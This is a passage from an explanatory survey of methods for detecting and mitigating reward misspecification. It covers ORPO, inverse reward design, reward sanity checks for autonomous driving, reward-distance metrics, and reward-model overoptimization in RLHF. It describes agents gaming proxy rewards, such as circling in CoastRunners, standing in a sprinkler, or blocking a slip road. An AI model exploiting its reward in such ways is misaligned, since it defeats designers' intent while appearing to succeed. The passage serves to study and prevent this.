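Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Their method, ORPO, maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is its share of time under the new policy divided by its share under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's shares, minus 1.

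In the traffic example λ is about 0.29, and for simplicity each situation counts as one state-action pair:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | χ² | Proxy reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0 | 0.515 |
| Always smooth traffic | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Always a blocked slip road | 2 | −1 | 99 | −0.84 |

With the penalty, keeping traffic smooth earns more reward than blocking the road. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's proxy reward after the penalty is higher than the base policy's proxy reward, its true reward is higher too. The proof requires the policy to enter only situations that the base policy also visits, because the correlation gives no information about rewards elsewhere.

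The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions rather than of the situations they lead to, so it can miss a slow drift. In the diabetes task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty also uses KL divergence, which grows more slowly than √χ² as a situation becomes rarer. If the blocked road in the example becomes ten times rarer, the KL divergence of always blocking it rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while √χ² rises from 9.9 to 31.6.

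To estimate χ² in larger tasks, ORPO trains a second network to tell the new policy's situations from the base policy's, and then trains the policy with PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on three of Pan's environments and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy there also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with χ² for both penalties:

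| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions (ORPO) | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

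In all four tasks, ORPO did better than the base policy and training on the proxy alone did worse. ORPO closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the COVID-19 task. In the tomato grid, ORPO beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward cannot have found the best policy there. A fifth test used a language model, where penalizing differences in occupancy measures is equivalent to penalizing differences in action distributions. In that test, a χ² penalty did slightly better than a KL divergence penalty.

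These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for each and reported the best result. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot choose a strength that way, or use the formula for λ, because it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. However, ORPO worked fairly well over a wide range of strengths, so a rough guess may be good enough.

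Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If P is the policy's improvement over the base policy on the proxy, in standard deviations, then its improvement on the true reward is at least

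r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

also in standard deviations. For the policy that keeps traffic smooth, this guarantees an improvement of 0.57, compared with 0.45 from Laidlaw's theorem. The actual improvement is 0.99. In a variant for rewards built from named features, the worst reward function is a short list of weights, which tells designers which faults in the proxy would hurt the policy most.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies beat ORPO's on worst-case reward in five environments, which is not surprising because their method trains for worst-case reward. The higher average rewards and lower variation they report over a wide range of correlations are better evidence. Designers must still choose a value for r.

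All these guarantees are relative to the base policy, so they are worth little if it is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a reference policy only for contrast. Their method, PBRR, trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between its trajectories and those of the reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy:

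repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

PBRR keeps g close to zero on trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. Where the proxy disagrees with the preference, the method can either raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. It favours lowering, on the assumption that most harmful proxies give too much reward to bad behaviour, as CoastRunners did to circling. It relies less on this assumption as training goes on, in case the assumption is wrong.

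On Pan's benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that PBRR matched or beat methods that learn a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer preferences. But a program generated those preferences from the true reward, using the partial-return model. People did not follow this model closely in the delivery-van experiments, so human preferences might repair the proxy less well.

### The written reward as evidence

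A proxy reward can also fail because the world changes after the designer writes the proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it based on the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training world contains only dirt, grass and targets, and her function doesn't penalise lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the function literally, it drives straight in.

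The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her own standards in the training world. A reward function here is a list of weights on features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. If w* is the true list, w̃ is the one Alice writes and M̃ is the training world, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · expected true return in M̃ of an agent trained on w̃)

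The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 her choice is random, and a large β means that she almost always picks the best proxy. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

Here P(w*) is the agent's belief before it sees the proxy. Suppose the training world offers a path of six dirt squares and a shortcut of four squares, three of them grass. Every step costs 1, and the robot wants to know whether Alice's true penalty for a grass square is 2 or 0. She can write a proxy that leads to the dirt path or one that leads to the shortcut, and she writes the first. With β = 1:

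| True penalty for grass | True return of the dirt path | True return of the shortcut | Probability that Alice writes the dirt-path proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −10 | 98% |
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

If the robot initially considered both penalties equally likely, it now thinks there is an 89% chance (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12)) that Alice wants it to avoid grass.

The robot learns nothing from the same calculation about how Alice feels about lava. No path in the training world crosses any, so she would have been equally likely to write her proxy whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot remains uncertain even though her proxy gives lava a definite value.

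The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 20, every step costs 1, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A five-step route crosses two lava squares and a nine-step route avoids them:

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −5 | 15 | 35 | 15 | −5 |
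| Around the lava | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the reward functions it considers possible still drives through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make theirs plan for the worst case. Worst-case planning depends on where each reward function's zero is set, which is otherwise arbitrary, so the robot also needs a reference point to compare its options against. In their tests, the best reference point was the average features of the behaviour that the proxy reward produces in the training world.

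"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on random maps with 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a lava detector that Alice's reward ignored. In another, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. This imitates the boat race, where points and winning seemed to go together until the agent scored points without winning. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier's guess at the terrain. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference involved planning on terrain the classifier had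 already labelled, which made it harder to infer both a suitable reward function and how uncertain to be about it.

As the last table also shows, the main drawback of this caution is that the robot would have avoided the unknown squares even if they had held gold, with a weight of +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer instead. They also note that the method is slow in a large world, because it has to solve a planning problem for many possible reward functions, and that it cannot find the true reward if no weighted sum of its features comes close.

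The assumption about the designer is harder to fix. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still requires the proxy to lead to nearly optimal behaviour in the training world. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that Pan's proxies do not meet this requirement. In the Hungry Thirsty study, more than half of the experts wrote functions that failed in the hardest layouts of the world they were training in. In CoastRunners, the method would make things worse. The score led to circling in the same game it was meant for, so an agent that assumed its designers were competent would take the circling as evidence of what they wanted.

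Designers may write better rewards if they can consider one environment at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the robot infers a single true reward from these proxies. If one environment contains lava, its proxy specifies how the robot should treat the lava. The method assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, so if the designer overlooks the same thing in all of them, the robot will become confident in the wrong reward.

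## How can a reward function be checked against human judgement before training?

People found most of the faults described so far only after training an agent and watching it. A designer can find many of them sooner, because a reward function gives a return to any trajectory, even an imagined one. The designer can describe two drives, add up the rewards for each, and check whether the one people would prefer has the higher return.

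Knox and colleagues turned this idea into a list of eight "sanity checks" and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten had published a full description of its task, so they did this mostly by writing to the authors.

| Check | What to look for | Findings in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
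| Preference orderings | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the return ranks the other | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | A risk that people would refuse but the return makes worthwhile | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn no reward, such as passengers' comfort | Not counted |
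| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Changing the reward until the agent does well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete specification | No statement of the reward function, discount factor, time step or conditions that end an episode | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, but failing one of the last four is only a warning.

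The 13 papers with clear shaping rewarded cars for behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Each of these rules of thumb is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes, or mentioned a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only three reported the return, so readers of the other five could not easily tell whether collisions came from the learning algorithm or from the reward.

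The loophole check starts with a trajectory in which a trained agent behaves badly. The designer edits out the bad behaviour with as few changes as possible, then calculates the return of each version. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues suspect that the driving papers' reward functions had no blatant loopholes because trial-and-error tuning had already removed them.

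### Is crashing better than staying parked?

To check preference orderings, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in the tenth a collision seemed to be impossible. The table shows five of the nine:

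| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, but its description of the reward function gives −2,342, which also fits its later results.)

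Only the first two reward functions in the table rank the crash below staying parked. The other three get this wrong, as do the remaining four of the nine, although one of those is for a racing game and shouldn't be judged by public-road standards.

The CARLA function shows how this happens. It gives 1 for each metre of progress, so a car that crashes after 500 metres has already received 500, plus 3 for gaining speed. Complete collision damage subtracts 0.00002, and leaving the lane subtracts 2. The designers included a penalty for crashing, but the reward for one metre of progress is 50,000 times as large.

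For these calculations, Knox and colleagues assumed that the car drove well until it crashed. Where a paper didn't give the length of a trip, they usually assumed 1 km. They also left out discounting, although the agents in nearly all the papers were trained with it. Discounting would not help the CARLA function, because the penalty comes at the end of the drive and would count for even less.

The same comparison works for policies. Suppose a designer rewards a car for the fraction of its route it completes. One policy always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both have an expected return of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work.

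### How many crashes would the reward accept?

A penalty of just over 501 for a crash would put the CARLA function's three drives in the right order. But real driving always involves some risk, and a function that correctly ranks a drive certain to end in a crash may still reward driving that risks a crash far too often.

Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. The order is right. If a policy crashes on a fraction c of its drives, its expected return is

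10(1 − c) − 50c = 10 − 60c

This is above 0 whenever c is below 1/6, so the reward function favours driving over staying parked as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues call the tipping point an indifference point. The continuity condition of expected utility theory guarantees that one exists. If p is the share of drives that succeed, it solves

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

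which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

In the example, p = 50/60, or about 83%. To make the result easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens after half a trip:

km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

With trips of 1 km, the example accepts one collision every 5.5 km. The two published functions that passed the previous check give these results:

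| Task | Trip length | p | Accepted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 20 m | 0.835 | One collision every 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | 40 m | 0.962 | One collision every 1.02 km |

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash, which works out to roughly once every 2,000 km. Even the stricter of the two functions would allow 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre. The other seven functions have no such limit, since they rank even a certain crash above staying parked.

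The stricter result is also generous to the crowd function, because Knox and colleagues stopped counting reward after two minutes, although the original task doesn't end then. The function subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, so without the cutoff, a car that stayed parked for more than about 39 minutes would have a lower return than one that crashed.

The CARLA function would need a crash penalty of about 2 million, compared with 1 for each metre of progress, to allow no more collisions than the drunk teenager has. One objection is that, with such a large penalty, an agent that drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked earns more reward than driving, and never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the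 designer can still judge the result by a fixed reward function.

Choosing the penalty is easier if every term has the same unit, and Knox and colleagues propose using money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. A designer could compare this with the price of fuel or the value of a passenger's time. Other effects, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are harder to value in dollars.

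### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A designer can run these checks on a handful of drives, but a learned reward model may go wrong in situations nobody thinks to check, so researchers have also tried to compare whole reward functions. The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that training can fail even when the reward is right and succeed even when it is wrong. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned to rank A first, C second and B third, the agent will go to A and its behaviour will look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's last choice.

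Subtracting one reward function from the other is a poor way to measure how much they differ, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying a function by 100 produces one that is far from the original, although both rank all policies identically. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but they can rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking, so it should be a pseudometric, which can be zero for two functions that are not identical (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

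Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first stage removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the designer draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random, independently of each other. The three extra terms are the discounted average reward for moves that start from s′, minus the average for moves that start from s, minus the discounted average over all moves. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has lowered the rewards for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the first average cancels the change, and the second does the same for s.

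For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen with a discount factor of 0.9. Function A gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Function B is the same but with shaping, where the kitchen has a potential of 3 and the hall has 0:

| Step | Function A | Function B | Either function after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
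| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The second stage calculates the correlation, ρ (rho), between the two sets of adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change it. Functions A and B have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, whereas their original rewards had a correlation of 0.78. A function that rewarded every change of room would have a correlation of 0 with A and a distance of 0.71. One that rewarded the hall instead of the kitchen would have the maximum distance of 1.

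### What the distances guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong function. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for reward functions A and B, then by the standards of A, the second policy's expected return falls short of the first's by at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of A's rewards. K measures how poorly the sample of steps used for the comparison covers the steps that the two policies take. The limit holds even in environments the designer has not seen, provided the sample covers them.

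In practice the limit is loose. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so with ‖R_A‖ = 1 the formula gives a tighter limit than this only when K × D is below 1/8. For a uniform sample, K is only guaranteed to be at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 for a grid of 100 squares and five actions. Gleave and colleagues still found in experiments that EPIC distance predicts how well the trained policies perform, although it hardly predicted scores on the BIRD benchmark.

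EPIC also has trouble with impossible steps. Because it draws S and S′ independently, most of its steps in a large maze would be jumps between distant squares. A reward model has never seen such jumps, so its outputs for them are unreliable, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a distance called DARD that mostly avoids them. It keeps EPIC's two stages but draws next states from the environment's own dynamics:

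C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. The last term may still pair two squares that are not neighbours, but both lie close to the real step. But the result now depends on the dynamics, so it may not carry over to an environment that works differently. DARD also comes without a proven limit on how much an agent could lose.

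Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances also use the dynamics, and they ignore one more irrelevant difference between reward functions. Suppose a lottery ticket wins 1% of the time. One reward function gives 100 for a winning ticket, and another gives 1 for buying any ticket. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so their STARC distance is zero, while EPIC can treat them as different. If the odds might change, EPIC's result is safer to use.

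One way to compute a STARC distance is to choose any policy π and replace each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return of π from each state and S′ is the next state that the environment produces. The designer then rescales both adjusted functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result limits the worst-case loss from above and below. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function cannot do much harm by the standards of the other, even if training stops short of the best policy. A large distance guarantees that it could do real harm.

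Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can give a lower limit in every environment, because where actions have no effect, every policy is equally good under any reward. This is compatible with the STARC result because STARC measures distance within one known environment.

All three distances have a serious limitation because they need a second reward function to compare with. A designer who had a trustworthy reference would have little need to check the new function, except to confirm that shaping or an approximation that is easier to compute had not spoiled it. Gleave and colleagues accept that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and trusting the largest cluster. But models can agree because they share a mistake, for example if they all learned from people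 who could not see a robot's grip in the camera footage.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

People can often rank behaviour even when they can't write down a reward for it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses such rankings in place of a reference reward. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far the returns agree with a person's ranking of the same trajectories, or of lotteries between them. The score is Kendall's tau-b:

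score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and in the returns, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The paper's example uses the same three returns as the drive that accepts one crash in six, and adds a policy that crashes on one drive in ten:

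| Option | Expected return | Order by return | Order by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe drive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs, of which five agree and one disagrees, so the score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or 0.67. If the designer lowers the return of a crash to −90, the risky policy and the parked car tie at 0, and the score rises to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −100, all six pairs agree and the score is 1.

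Even with a reward of −100 for a crash, the reward function favours driving over parking until one drive in eleven ends in a crash. The score doesn't reflect this because the list contains no policy that crashes on, say, 5% of its drives. Even a perfect score shows agreement with human judgement only on the options that someone ranked. The score also counts every pair equally, so ranking a crash above a safe drive lowers it no more than putting two nearly identical drives in the wrong order.

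Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the score. In endless tasks with discounting, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either. Potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged in these tasks if the two behaviours in each pair have the same chances of starting in each state. The score evaluates the discount factor as well as the rewards, so a designer can use the score to test whether a lower discount factor would reverse any of the person's preferences.

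Someone has to choose the trajectories, and the researchers recommend a varied set because ranking similar drives reveals little about the rest of the task. They took theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so some training came first, but human demonstrations would also work. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

### Does the score help people choose?

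The same researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants watched videos of 12 trajectories and saw a ranking of them that supposedly came from an expert. Sometimes they saw only the reward values, sometimes also each function's score, and sometimes the score and a plot comparing the two rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained with the chosen function spent more steps without hunger than agents trained with the other, averaged over three algorithms and many settings.

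| Information | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the score and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, six of the 11 did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, as were the reductions in workload. Most participants preferred the version with the plot, partly because it showed which trajectories a reward function had put in the wrong place.

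However, no expert took part. The researchers generated the ranking from the same performance metric they later used to judge participants' choices. A real expert might rank inconsistently or care about something the metric leaves out. Participants spent about half as long on their choices when they had the score, but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also left out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking, which for 12 trajectories settles the order of 66 pairs.

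The study also does not show how well the participants understood the reward functions. They could have done well by simply picking the function with the higher score, so the 93% may mainly reflect how well the score predicts training. Ten of the 11 said that a version with the score gave them the best understanding, but the study did not test their understanding, for instance by asking them to predict what an agent would do.

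### Tuning and learning rewards with the score

A follow-up from January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a more realistic task and expert. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change of weights, all participants saw the new returns for both clips in every pair. Six of the eleven also saw the score.

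The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents trained on weights from the group that had the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the control group. The group with the score also reported a lower workload. The score contained no new information, since participants in the control group could have counted the agreeing pairs themselves.

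The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. The control group's average success rate was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. With five participants and success rates between 0 and 1, these figures are possible only if one person's weights led to almost perfect landings and the other four's led to almost none. If a second person's weights had worked as well, the control group's average would have doubled.

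Tuning was still slow. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so the researchers also let a program learn the reward. Counts of agreeing pairs jump from one whole number to the next, which leaves a learning algorithm no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replaced them with a smooth version:

soft score = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

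G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and a larger α brings the result closer to the original count.

When the model gets a comparison badly wrong, the usual method, cross-entropy, keeps pushing it hard to correct the error. The soft score levels off there, so it does little to correct the error. This helps if the person made a mistake, but it could be a drawback if the comparison is the only one that shows a rare but serious accident.

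| Task | Measure | Soft score | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo, a racing simulator, was statistically significant. The preferences there came from lap times, not human judgement. The learned weight on progress along the track was 7.0 with the soft score and 0.5 with cross-entropy, compared with a default of 1.0. In the other three tasks, both learned rewards fell well short of the environment's own.

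### Finding environments where the reward fails

A ranking cannot expose a fault that appears only in situations nobody has ranked. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program search for such situations. They build on inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Their program goes further by choosing which environment the designer should look at next:

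1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far.
2. The program works out which other reward functions the designer might have meant, and how likely each is.
3. It looks through many possible environments for the one where the designer's next answer would reduce this uncertainty most.
4. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward function.

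If H is the uncertainty about the true weights, w, the value of a new environment M is

H(w | answers so far) − E[H(w | answers so far and the answer for M)]

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two penalties for driving on grass, 0 and 2, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A map without grass would provide no information, since the designer's answer would be the same under either penalty. The map from the earlier example, where a shortcut crosses three squares of grass, would provide about 0.66 bits.

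He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, their method found good reward functions faster than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward function led to a crash.

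They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers tested the experts' rewards in new environments and counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards led to the fewest violations when the program had used this method to choose the environments for the design rounds. The method also found faults that the violation tests missed. In several environments the car narrowly avoided a collision, which broke no rule, but the experts rated its behaviour as poor.

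The method is practical when a program can quickly compute the best behaviour for a given reward. In each round, the program must do this for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, so 500 rewards and 100 environments would need 50,000 plans. The search would be far too slow if each plan required training an agent from scratch. The designer also has to supply a simulator whose environments resemble those the robot will meet, since the program can only propose situations the simulator contains.

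## How do reward and performance come apart in language models?

A program that searches for revealing environments needs a simulator and a list of measurable features. Designers of language models have neither for most requests, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. They usually train a reward model instead, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The language model is the policy. It gets a prompt, writes an answer and receives that number as its reward. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A whole answer normally gets a single reward, so the reward and the return are the same number.

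### What a score of 3 means

To train a reward model, designers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula for these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It is the partial-return model from the delivery-van experiments, with the two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, in place of sums of rewards:

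P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

For each pair, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Adding the same number, c, to both scores leaves r₁ − r₂ unchanged, so the comparisons determine only this difference. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, c can also be different for every prompt. Here are two invented reward models that fit the same data equally well:

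| Prompt | Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Careful | 3 | −4 |
| Medical question | Careless | 1 | −6 |
| Request for a poem | Good | 0 | 3 |
| Request for a poem | Dull | −2 | 1 |

Both models give the better answer to each prompt an 88% chance of being preferred, but they assign different scores. Model A gives the careful medical answer a 3, while model B gives the good poem a 3 and scores a dull poem above the careful medical answer.

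This does no harm in training, because the shift is the same for every answer to a prompt, but it matters to people who read the scores. A designer who shows users only answers that score above 2, or who concludes from average scores that a model is better at medicine than at poetry, is relying on score levels that the comparisons did not determine. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends the warning to whole subject areas. If nobody has compared answers about code with answers from another area, there is no basis for comparing their scores.

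Comparisons between answers to different prompts could fill this gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid them, and argues that they can make the labels more reliable because the answers tend to differ more in quality. But labelers would have to judge which of two unlike answers is better, such as a poem and a piece of medical advice.

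Differences between scores do have a unit. Under the formula, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 means 95%, provided that the model's probabilities match how often people really prefer each answer. The size of the scores also affects training, because RLHF usually maximises

average reward − λ · KL

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the initial model's. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so it lets the policy move further away.

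### When the score keeps rising

A rising score during training does not guarantee better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the score and the quality of the answers diverge. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's answers averaged 0.

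They then optimised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.99 for n = 16, peak at 1.25 for n of about 1,400, and fall to 1.16 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000.

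Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the policy's gold score at a given distance from the initial model, and had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

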